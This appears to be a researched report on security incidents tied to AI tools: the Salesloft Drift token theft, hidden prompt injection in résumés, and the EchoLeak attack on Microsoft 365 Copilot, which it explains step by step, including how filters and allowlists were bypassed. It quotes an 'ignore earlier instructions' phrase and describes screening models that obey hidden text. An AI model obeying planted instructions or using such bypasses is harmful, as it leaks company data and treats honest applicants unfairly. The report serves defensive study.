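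Mercor's business continued to grow. On 10 November 2026 the company announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) quotes Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, as saying that gross sales had reached an annual rate of $3 billion and that the number of customers had more than doubled in a year to over 100. These figures, which are the company's own, suggest that the loss of Meta's work, however long it lasted, did little to deter other clients or investors.

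Mercor now also wants to help ordinary companies test and train AI agents on their own work. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the laboratories and these new clients use the same network of experts and the same model-training infrastructure. Unless Mercor keeps its clients' data well separated, another stolen credential could expose many more companies than the one stolen in March did.

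## Drift: stolen access tokens of a sales chatbot, 2025

In August 2025, seven months before the attack on LiteLLM, thieves copied customer records from companies that used a chatbot called Drift on their websites. They had broken into the systems of its vendor, Salesloft, and taken the access tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. The tokens let them request the records directly, without deceiving a language model. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot and Sentry cases, by contrast, a connected tool did harm by delivering planted text to a model.

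### Why customers gave Drift standing access

Drift is a chatbot that answers visitors on a company's website and passes promising ones to the sales staff. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought Drift in 2024. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up other companies' websites, used the chatbot to let any visitor get in touch (Cloudflare, 2025). According to The Record, companies typically connect Drift to other systems to track their dealings with customers. One of these systems is Salesforce, where many companies store their contacts, sales and support requests.

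Without this connection, the chatbot would not recognize long-standing clients, and someone would have to copy each new inquiry into Salesforce by hand. Visitors write at all hours, so an employee can't log in each time Drift needs access. Instead, an administrator logs in to Salesforce once and authorizes Drift through a standard called OAuth. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token and a *refresh token*, which Drift can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The connection can last for months or years without another login. Some customers also connected Drift to employees' mailboxes for a feature called Drift Email.

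### From a GitHub account to customers' tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, and posted the findings in its *Trust Center*. Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, automated jobs that run on GitHub. In its final summary, Mandiant dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March and reported that the intruders used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens to look for other secrets, and copied code and secrets held in environment variables. At some point they entered Drift's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the tokens for customers' connected software.

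CyberScoop pointed out in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account, and Mandiant's final summary doesn't settle this. Salesloft also hasn't described how the intruders got from GitHub to AWS. They probably found a working AWS key among the secrets they copied. Salesloft says it has since replaced secrets found in its code, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

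The thieves copied Salesforce records from 8 August, or possibly earlier, until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group. By 18 August, more than four months had passed since the first intrusion. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

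Salesloft then asked administrators to log in and reconnect Drift to Salesforce. This was risky because Salesloft had not yet established how the thieves got the first tokens, and every customer who reconnected gave the same platform a new one. Salesforce blocked the connection on 28 August, and Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, the date Mandiant gives for the end of the intrusion. Salesloft said in August that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity, and neither company has reported a theft using the new tokens.

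Salesloft also said at first that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google reported that the thieves had used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told Drift customers to treat every token stored in the platform or connected to it as compromised. Elastic, a software company, had received no warning. It found its Salesforce records untouched, but its investigation showed that Drift Email had exposed one mailbox.

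### How many organizations the theft affected

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) describes possible access to the data of "a small number" of customers. Both statements can be true, since 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers, and Google may have included organizations whose tokens the thieves held but never used. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to The Hacker News. Cloudflare's estimate of hundreds of affected organizations is probably the right order of magnitude.

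Several of the victims sell security products. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* lists Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) also lists as victims HackerOne and Workday, which was then buying Paradox, the McHire vendor. The victims' own network defenses could do little, because the thieves stole the tokens from Salesloft and used them at Salesforce.

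### Why the tokens worked and attracted little attention

A token represents an earlier login, in this case when an administrator authorized Drift. When a request arrives with the token, Salesforce checks that the token is valid and that it permits the request. It doesn't require a password or a code, because no person is there to enter one.

The thieves' requests also resembled Drift's normal work. Salesforce logged them under the account that customers had set up for the chatbot, which was supposed to read records automatically at any time of day. The thieves didn't have to guess passwords, so they didn't cause the run of failed logins that often reveals an intruder.

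Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of internet addresses, but the thieves used rented servers and Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. One of their programs used the name "Multi-Org-Fetcher" when it connected to Salesforce. A company could have spotted these signs if it had monitored its connected tools as closely as its employees' logins. The thieves tried to hide their activity by deleting their query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues say the logs survived.

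### Keys pasted into support tickets

The thieves copied customer accounts, lists of users, sales opportunities and support tickets. They then searched the copies for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a service companies use to store and analyze data. Google concluded that stealing such credentials was their main purpose.

Support tickets often contain secret keys. Suppose an online shop can't get its website to work with a vendor's service. The shop's engineer opens a ticket and pastes in the settings, including a secret key. The vendor solves the problem and closes the ticket, but the key stays in the text and may keep working for years. Anyone who reads the ticket can use the key to get into the shop's systems. Revoking Drift's tokens does not protect the shop, which may never have heard of Drift. Someone has to find the key and cancel it.

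Cloudflare saw what was probably an attempt to use a key in this way. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce records, the thieves tested whether an access token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers still worked, and it did not. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got the token, but suggests it could have come from another Drift customer's data.

Customers remained at risk after the vendors closed the original route. In January 2026 the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and extortion demands. IT Brew cites a report by the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had used data from the Drift theft, though Grubhub does not seem to have confirmed that link. Cory Michal, of the security vendor AppOmni, told IT Brew that other keys stolen from Salesforce records remain valid until each customer replaces them, and that he expected more extortion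 attempts.

### What happened at Cloudflare

According to Cloudflare's published timeline, the thieves logged in to the company's Salesforce records with Drift's credential on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days they listed the types of record, took a first sample of support cases and counted the accounts, contacts and users. They also studied how the support staff handled cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. After a pause of about two days, they returned on 16 August to count the support cases. On 17 August they switched to a different server and started a bulk export, which took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. They deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished.

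The thieves took the subject lines and text of the support cases, along with customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare says they did not compromise any of its services or infrastructure.

Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it, six days after the export and three days after they had revoked the tokens. Its investigators then reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs. The company disabled Drift's account and removed all of Salesloft's software. It also disconnected every other outside tool from Salesforce, reconnected them one at a time with new keys, and introduced a process to replace those keys every week.

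Cloudflare wrote programs to search the stolen text for its own access tokens and found 104. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity with any of them. But it could not replace the keys to other companies' services that customers had pasted into their tickets. On 2 September, sixteen days after the thieves took the text, Cloudflare told the affected customers to treat anything they had shared in a ticket as compromised.

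### What narrower or shorter-lived tokens would have changed

A sales chatbot has to look up visitors and record inquiries. It probably doesn't need to read every support ticket, let alone export them all at once. Cloudflare did not publish Drift's permissions, but the timeline shows that they allowed both. If the token had only let Drift find contacts and add inquiries, the thieves could still have collected names and email addresses, but not the ticket text containing the keys.

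Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and says this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down its Drift account and all connected integrations in April 2025, four months before the theft. Shutting down the integrations matters because a token left active remains a risk even after a company stops using the tool.

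Shorter-lived tokens would probably have helped less. The thieves took about four and a half days at Cloudflare, from the first login to the export. If Cloudflare had been replacing the credential weekly, thieves starting at a random point in the week would have had about a one in three chance of finishing before the next replacement. They could also have worked faster, since the export itself took less than four minutes. A token that expired after an hour would have lasted long enough for the export, and the thieves had also stolen refresh tokens. Short lifetimes are more useful against a token that a thief finds long after it was issued, such as the year-long ones in Bain's activity log.

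Restricting the token to Drift's known IP addresses would have blocked the logins that Cloudflare recorded, because they came from rented servers elsewhere. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions. The thieves might have evaded the restriction by sending their requests through Drift's own AWS account, which they had already entered, but this would have been harder and would probably have left traces at Salesloft.

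None of these measures is specific to AI. A calendar program with the same permissions would have exposed the same records. But companies have a reason to give chatbots broad access, because a chatbot that can read more records can answer more questions. As at Jack & Jill, safeguards on the model would not have helped. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that, in the month of the theft, the company tried to reduce the risk of prompt injection by requiring human confirmation before its own AI agents took certain actions, such as resetting a password. The Drift thieves would not have encountered this step, because they queried Salesforce without going through an agent.

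### Restored service, lawsuits and unidentified thieves

Salesloft brought Drift back online on 16 September 2025. Salesloft says that by then it had replaced customers' tokens and its own passwords, improved its logs, shortened sessions on internal systems and reduced privileges to the minimum each task needs. Salesforce had reconnected Salesloft's other products on 7 September, but was still blocking Drift in February 2026. In June 2026, Salesforce also cut off an app from Klue, another software vendor, after detecting unusual activity that may have exposed customer data through the app's connection (Salesforce, 2026).

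*Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports a proposed class action in federal court in Georgia. The suit alleges that the August breach exposed personal information of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with real estate companies that use AppFolio's software. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the claims.

A larger case against Salesforce, easily confused with this one, concerns data from the insurers Allianz and Farmers and the credit bureau TransUnion. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025) describes those breaches as social engineering, in which attackers trick a company's employees into giving them access. A federal judge in California created the larger case in January 2026 by combining 13 class actions, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach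 class actions in Northern California* (2026). The court largely refused to dismiss it that September, as Rothauser (2026) reports in *Salesforce Must Face Claims Over Customer Data Breach*, but it did not rule on the theft of Drift's tokens.

The thieves' identity is also uncertain. Google calls them UNC6395 and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1, but neither company has publicly identified them. IT Brew reports that they are apparently not part of ShinyHunters, the extortion group that BleepingComputer's sources blamed for the demands on Grubhub. Michal, however, thinks the two groups may overlap. If they are separate, the data must have changed hands after the theft. It is unclear whether anyone has been arrested or charged.

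## Hidden text in résumés

A job applicant who hides text in a résumé relies on a screening model reading what the recruiter can't see, and hopes to get a better score. This is a form of indirect prompt injection. The applicant lacks the access that outsiders had in the cases from McHire to Drift, where they reached data through logins, endpoints and stolen tokens and didn't have to deceive a language model.

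Three research teams published studies of hidden text in résumés between December 2025 and June 2026. One counted how often real résumés contain it, and the other two tested how much planted text changes a model's judgment. None measured whether such text has won a real applicant an interview.

### How invisible text reaches a screening model

Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found a hidden line at the bottom of an engineering applicant's résumé when he turned all the text black. The applicant had used white text to tell ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions and report that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for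 a legal and compliance job, according to People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*.

The trick works because people and software read a PDF differently. The file stores characters together with their font, size, color and position. A PDF viewer uses all of this to draw the page, so white letters on a white page are invisible. Screening software usually runs a text extractor, which copies the characters and ignores the color. The model therefore receives the white sentence as ordinary text, just like the applicant's work history.

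Besides color, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to hide text, including type of one point or smaller, text outside the page or behind a picture, and PDF layers that viewers don't display. For résumés in web format, *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) also lists comments in the page's code, document metadata and zero-width characters.

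The hidden text can be an *instruction injection*, a command to the model, such as to recommend the candidate whatever the résumé says. It can also be a *data injection*, which contains no command but adds material that might raise the score, such as a list of programming tools, the requirements copied from the job advertisement or an invented job. A model that reads a hidden list of tools still scores the résumé as the recruiter asked, but it bases the score partly on text the recruiter can't see.

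### Two detectors built for résumés

Zhang and colleagues studied 196,682 résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ, after the company had removed names and contact details. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant tracking systems, the databases where companies keep applications, and went back to July 2019. The team included a hireEZ employee, and hireEZ has built both of the team's detectors into its products, so the company has an interest in the detectors' success, but the team published the code.

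The cheaper detector, called the Hybrid Cascade Detector, begins with four checks that need no language model. It looks for type smaller than about four points and for text whose color nearly matches the background. It also draws each piece of text as an image and checks whether the area is almost uniform or contains almost no ink. About 2 percent of résumés fail at least one check. The detector sends only the suspicious excerpts from these résumés to a language model (GPT-5), which decides whether each looks like an attempt to manipulate screening or a harmless accident.

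The other detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, turns every page into an image and has GPT-5 look for extracted text that doesn't appear in the image. This can catch a method of hiding that the four checks don't cover, but the model sometimes flags plainly visible text as missing, especially in long documents. The analyzer also takes about 25 seconds and costs about 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and a hundredth of a cent for the cascade detector.

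Both detectors use a language model to read text that may contain commands to language models. Barach notes that such a detector is vulnerable to the manipulation it is supposed to detect. An applicant who knew about the cascade detector could add a sentence telling it that the excerpt was harmless.

The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand. They counted a flag as correct if the text was really in the file, a reader could hardly see it, and its content looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

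| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Correct flags or missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

A detector's *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. The cascade detector flagged 793 of these résumés, including 517 that the visual detector also flagged. If all 517 shared flags and 60 percent of the other 276 were correct, about 683 flags were correct, for a precision of 86.1 percent. The same calculation gives 92.7 percent for the visual detector. Zhang and colleagues chose the cascade detector for the full count because it was much cheaper.

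### What 2,030 flags amount to

The cascade detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03 percent of the total. Its precision was 86.1 percent in the hand check, which didn't cover the tracking-system résumés. If it did equally well on those, about 1,750 of the flags are correct and about 280 are mistakes, so about 0.9 percent of all the résumés were correctly flagged as containing hidden text.

Few of these résumés contained commands. Instruction injection made up 9.5 percent of the 993 flags in the matching product and 4.3 percent of the 1,037 in the tracking systems. The rest were data injection. Roughly 140 résumés contained instruction injection, or about one in 1,400 of all the résumés. In about 60 percent of the 140, the applicant combined several techniques, such as an order to ignore previous instructions followed by a verdict on the candidate. About 28 percent only asked that the applicant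 be hired. The researchers found none of the meaningless strings that academic attackers compute to steer a particular model.

A typical applicant pool would therefore often include hidden text but seldom a hidden command. If 1 percent of applicants hide text, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If 0.07 percent hide a command, the chance is about 7 percent.

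These figures cover only the hidden text that the detector found. Zhang and colleagues call missed cases rare because they found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged. But even if 3 percent of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Three percent of 61,151 is about 1,800 résumés, more than twice the roughly 720 that the two detectors together flagged correctly. The true share of résumés with hidden text could therefore be between about 1 and 4 percent. Finding none in a sample of 1,000 unflagged résumés would lower the 3 percent limit to about 0.3 percent.

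Other counts vary widely. Entrepreneur, citing the New York Times, reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10 percent of the résumés it scans with AI. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, reported 1 percent. Yet when Greenhouse surveyed 1,200 American job seekers, 41 percent admitted to having used hidden text to get past AI filters. The survey is a poor guide to how many résumés contain hidden text, because it counts everyone who has tried the trick, even someone who used it in only one of fifty applications. Some respondents may also have confused it with the ordinary practice of adding keywords from the job advertisement.

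### The rise in 2024 and the later decline

In the tracking systems, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the share fell from about 1.5 percent in mid-2024 to about 1 percent in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that applicants then became more cautious as employers started looking for it.

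Duke University, where one of the researchers works, described the practice as accelerating. Its announcement, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025. This seems to refer to the estimated number of résumés with hidden text in the matching product. If that number rose sevenfold while the rate fell by a third, the product must have handled about ten times as many résumés by the end of the period. In that case, recruiters had more manipulated résumés to deal with even though an individual applicant had become less likely to submit one.

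### Why general-purpose detectors missed most hidden text

Companies can already buy or download programs that detect prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor caught 7 of the 100 and raised five false alarms, a precision of 58 percent. PromptGuard caught 5 and raised six false alarms, a precision of 46 percent. DataSentinel caught 87, but it flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 résumés, so its precision was only 0.9 percent.

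PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for text that instructs a model. A hidden line naming three programming tools contains no instructions and reads like any other line in an engineer's résumé. Only its color or size shows that it was hidden, and plain text preserves neither. Résumés are also long, so a short command is easy to miss.

The 5 and 7 percent figures may understate how well PromptArmor and PromptGuard detect the attacks they were built to find. If the 100 résumés resembled the others from the matching product, only nine or ten contained commands, and the two tools may have caught half or more of those. The comparison also favors the new detectors, because both had already flagged all 100 résumés.

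### Whether hidden keywords count as prompt injection

Applicants hid keywords in résumés long before language models screened them. Fortune (2024) described white text as a loophole that job seekers were "resurrecting". Zhang and colleagues found it in résumés from 2019, when its likely targets were programs that searched for keywords. They still count it as prompt injection, because the applicant plants text in the model's input to get a result the employer wouldn't want. Treating it the same way is also practical, because comparing the visible page with the extracted text exposes both hidden keywords and hidden commands.

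But a model that gives credit for hidden keywords is still following the recruiter's instruction to score the text. A simple program that counts keywords would make the same mistake, even though it can't follow instructions in the text. Hidden keywords also need a different fix from hidden commands. A model that perfectly separated its operator's instructions from an applicant's data would ignore a hidden command but still score hidden keywords, because they are data.

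Hidden commands to the screening model are clearly prompt injection, but hidden keywords mostly aren't. A command would still be an attack if the text were visible, whereas a visible list of tools is a normal part of a résumé. Hidden keywords are wrong because the applicant conceals them, and sometimes because they are false.

The headline figure varies by a factor of almost fifteen depending on the definition. Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) reports that at least 1 percent of the résumés contained "concealed instructions", and Duke's announcement uses similar words. That figure covers any hidden text that the detector judged manipulative, while only 0.07 percent of the résumés contained hidden instructions.

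### What one sentence does to a ranking

The hireEZ data can't show whether hidden text works, because it contains no hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to attack a live system. Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* reports the view of many recruiters that hidden prompts influence neither the software nor the people using it. This may be true of the systems they know, but an experiment suggests it isn't true of every model.

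*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how two models ranked pools of ten invented applicants for an IT support job. In some pools all ten had five years of experience, and in others half had five years and half had ten. The researchers added one sentence, which contained no new qualifications, to one résumé and compared its rank with and without the addition. One version of the sentence praised the candidate as unusually well qualified. The other instructed the model to rank the candidate first, whatever the résumé contained.

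The table gives the average number of places gained and, in parentheses, how often the candidate moved up.

| Who added the sentence | Sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | Praise | 4.2 (86%) | 0.6 (7%) |
| One of ten equal candidates | Command | 4.1 (85%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| A stronger candidate in a mixed pool | Praise | 1.5 (59%) | 0.1 (14%) |
| A stronger candidate in a mixed pool | Command | 2.0 (79%) | 1.0 (49%) |
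| A weaker candidate in a mixed pool | Praise | 3.0 (41%) | 0.0 (7%) |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed pool | Command | 6.5 (93%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Among equal candidates, the average starting rank is 5.5, so the average gain can't exceed 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, plain praise raised candidates as much as a command did, and both came close to that limit. This shows that hidden text can raise a candidate's rank without containing a command. Baxi and colleagues didn't test lists of keywords, the most common kind of hidden text in the hireEZ data.

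The paper says weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates its result for DeepSeek-V3.2. If five weaker candidates start in the bottom five of ten places, their average rank is 8. An average gain of 6.5 places would then put them first or second on average, ahead of people with twice the experience.

The benefit shrank as more candidates added the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten had done so. This is partly arithmetic, because ten candidates share ten places, so their average gain must be zero if they all add the sentence. But only about 1 percent of résumés contain hidden text, so an applicant who uses it will usually face few others in the same pool who do, and that is when it helps most.

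GPT-4o-mini was released in 2024, and newer models may respond quite differently. The setup was also easy to attack because the prompt didn't warn about planted instructions, and the candidates all met the minimum requirement and had nearly identical résumés. The experiment shows that one sentence can decide a close ranking, but not how often this happens with current models or in a company's full hiring process.

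### Four kinds of hidden text in four places

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of attacks on nine models, three of them at two reasoning settings. The tests used 150 pairings of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The models rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if it raised the rating.

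The attacks were a direct command, hidden keywords, an invented job, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements. The table shows the attack success rate without any defense for six of the twelve model configurations.

| Model and reasoning setting | Command | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
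| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 83% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The false notice worked best on most models. It says the recruiter now wants something else, so a model can follow it while trying to apply the employer's criteria. Keywords did worst on most models, even though applicants use data injection far more often than commands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer keywords because many real systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, where an extra skill would count but a command would be dropped. Mu and colleagues gave the profiles directly to the model, so their test doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

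On average, the four attacks succeeded against GPT-5 mini about 95 percent of the time at the minimal reasoning setting and about 21 percent at the high setting. At the minimal setting, the success rate hardly depended on the content of the hidden text, so almost any addition may have raised the rating. Running the same test with harmless hidden text would show how much of the effect came from the attacks.

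The researchers also compared four places for the text: the beginning and end of the profile's "About" section, metadata fields such as the candidate's current position, and the end of the résumé. In their results, they report that metadata fields were the most effective place for most models, but in their discussion they call the end of the résumé consistently the most effective. Their figures show the highest success rate for metadata in six of the twelve configurations, the end of the résumé in four, and the beginning of the "About" section in two. A company would therefore gain little by guarding only one place.

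### Defenses and what they cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tried two defenses. The first was a one-line warning in the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. The second, called FIDS, was extra training on 10,000 general texts, each with an unrelated instruction inserted, until the model learned to point it out. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 42 percent of the time on average across the four places. The warning reduced this to 32 percent, FIDS to 27 percent and both together to 16 percent. The warning did almost nothing against the false notice about relaxed requirements, which still succeeded 81 percent of the time.

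The defenses also made the model reject more applicants who had hidden nothing. Without them, it accepted 46.2 percent of these applicants as potential or strong matches. This fell to 33.7 percent with the warning, 35.9 percent with FIDS and 26.8 percent with both. Mu and colleagues describe the combination as preserving 80.6 percent of the system's usefulness, because acceptance fell by 19.4 percentage points. But that drop equals 42 percent of the applicants the model originally accepted. An employer who used both defenses to keep out the 1 percent of applicants who hide text could reject far more honest people than cheats.

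Some of the rejected candidates may not have suited the job, since there was no reliable answer as to who did. Three of the undefended models agreed on the rating for only 21 percent of 463 pairings. One, from DeepSeek, accepted 80 percent of the candidates, while Gemini accepted 20 percent. Three people with hiring experience agreed on only 33 percent of a smaller set. For many applicants, the employer's choice of model may matter more than any text another candidate hides. Attacks still had a clear effect on the 19 candidates all three people had rejected. The models upgraded about 5 percent of them without an attack and 42 percent with one.

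A gentler approach is for the screening software to discard text that wouldn't appear on the page, which removes hidden keywords and commands without judging the applicant. Barach combined this filter with two others and a "fence", the usual delimiters and warning around untrusted text, and tested the combination on 104 invented documents. Without the fence, the three filters let 17 percent of the attacks through, because some reworded commands were visible, or became visible to the model, and got past the list of suspicious phrases. With the fence, no attacks succeeded.

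That zero is an assumption, because Barach used a simulated screener that he had programmed to obey text outside the fence and ignore commands inside it. He acknowledges that a real model would still follow some commands inside it. His more useful observation is that hiding text makes an attack easier to detect, whatever its wording. The four attacks his detector missed were all reworded commands in visible text, which a recruiter could also read. The software doesn't yet handle PDFs, the format of the résumés in the hireEZ study.

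### False accusations and opaque screening

An applicant can submit hidden text without knowing it. Zhang and colleagues checked flags by hand, and the mistaken ones included flags on decorative text in the background color, watermarks left by file converters, and unusual headers and footers. Even a flag they counted as correct doesn't prove intent. One of the researchers, Tianlong Chen, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text. Such a template could include a list of skills that looks just like a deliberate data injection.

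At 86.1 percent precision, about one flag in seven is wrong. That may be acceptable if a recruiter then checks the file, but an employer who rejected flagged résumés automatically would turn away innocent applicants, few of whom would ever learn why. Greenhouse reviews 300 million résumés a year, according to Entrepreneur. If a platform of that size used this detector and got the same error rate, it would wrongly flag about 430,000 of them.

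The mistakes may affect some groups of applicants more than others. Barach points out that unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates available to an applicant. In hireEZ's matching product, the detector flagged 1.29 percent of résumés from Asia and 1.01 percent of those from North America. Different templates could explain some of the gap, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using such differences to prejudge applicants. Barach advises employers to send a flag and its evidence to a human reviewer rather than reject the applicant automatically.

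Some people in the recruiting business blame employers. Deepali Vyas, a recruiting executive quoted by Black Enterprise, argues that the hiring process is at fault if it can't tell a great candidate from a "well-prompted one". According to People Matters, Sarah Franklin, head of the personnel software company Lattice, says many candidates see hiring as a "black box", which gives them a reason to experiment. Fortune (2025), reporting on Greenhouse's survey, notes that applicants may see their own use of AI as "leveling the playing field". They can't see the criteria, question a score or find out whether a person read their application.

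This helps explain the practice but is a weaker excuse for it, because most of the harm falls on other applicants rather than the employer. In Baxi and colleagues' pools of equal candidates, every place one applicant gained was lost by someone else. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the other nine lost about half a place each on average. That is a small loss for most of them, but someone who drops from third to fourth misses out on an interview if the recruiter interviews only three. Baxi and colleagues add that applicants with less access to coaching or AI tools may suffer most.

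Hiding text in a résumé is easier to excuse when the text is true. An engineer who knows Java and hides the word for fear that the software will overlook the skill misleads the recruiter less than one who invents it. The hireEZ study doesn't distinguish between these cases because the researchers didn't verify what the résumés claimed.

Employers could reduce the incentive to hide text by telling applicants that software will screen them and what it looks for. Clubic's *Des candidats cachent des instructions dans leur CV pour piéger les IA* reports that the French data protection authority, CNIL, has begun inspecting recruitment software and is checking whether employers tell candidates that they use algorithms. Applicants who use a template can protect themselves from a false accusation by copying the whole résumé into a plain text editor, which usually reveals any hidden text it contains.

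## Planted instructions in email and error reports: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Sentry

Outsiders can plant instructions for an AI system in a company mailbox or error tracker as well as in a résumé, but staff are less likely to expect them there. In 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, showed that one email from outside could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data. In June 2026 the Israeli startup Tenet Security reported that a fake error report could make programming agents run an outsider's code. Both attacks used indirect prompt injection, as the job applicants did, but they put company secrets and programmers' computers at risk.

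### How a stranger's email reached Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions and drafts text for them. It first searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, then gives the relevant passages to a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2025). Only employees can question Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may later give that email to the model. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs used this route. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalog of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

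The attacker first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email without knowing what the employee would ask. Such systems, including McKinsey's Lilli, typically retrieve passages close in meaning to the question, so a short email about one subject would match few questions. Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on subjects that staff often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and put the same instructions in each section. An employee who asked about parental leave could then get an answer based on both the leave policy and the attacker's email. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but does not say how often.

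### Where each safeguard failed

Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier, a program trained to recognize planted instructions and block them before they reach the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as a request to its recipient, with no mention of AI. Ravia blames a shortage of good examples for training such classifiers. More examples would probably help, but business email is full of requests to collect or summarize information, and a sentence that is harmless when a colleague reads it can be harmful when Copilot does.

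The model now followed the instructions, but Copilot could not send email on its own. *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), points out this limit. Aim Labs therefore had Copilot add a link to its answer, with the stolen data written into the link's address. If the employee clicked the link, the attacker's server would receive the data.

The second safeguard, which removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, failed to prevent this. Copilot wrote its answers in Markdown, a simple notation with several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them. The program that displayed the answer still turned those into links, so the link appeared on the employee's screen. A filter that checked the finished page, where all links have the same form, would have been harder to evade.

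Aim Labs then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads without a click, as in OWASP's scenario. The gap in the link filter also let the image through.

The third safeguard was a list of domains from which the browser could load images while showing Copilot's page. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser could not load an image from it directly. But the list had almost thirty entries, mostly for Microsoft's own services, and one of these, part of Teams, would fetch an outside web address on request. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams, whose own requests the list did not restrict, contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The page fetcher at Jack & Jill had a similar fault. Aim Labs had also found a SharePoint service that could pass on the data, but only if the employee first accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar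 site.

Copilot also normally cites the documents it used for an answer, and a citation to a stranger's email might have made the employee wonder about it. The planted text told Copilot not to cite the email. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

### What "zero-click" means and what could leak

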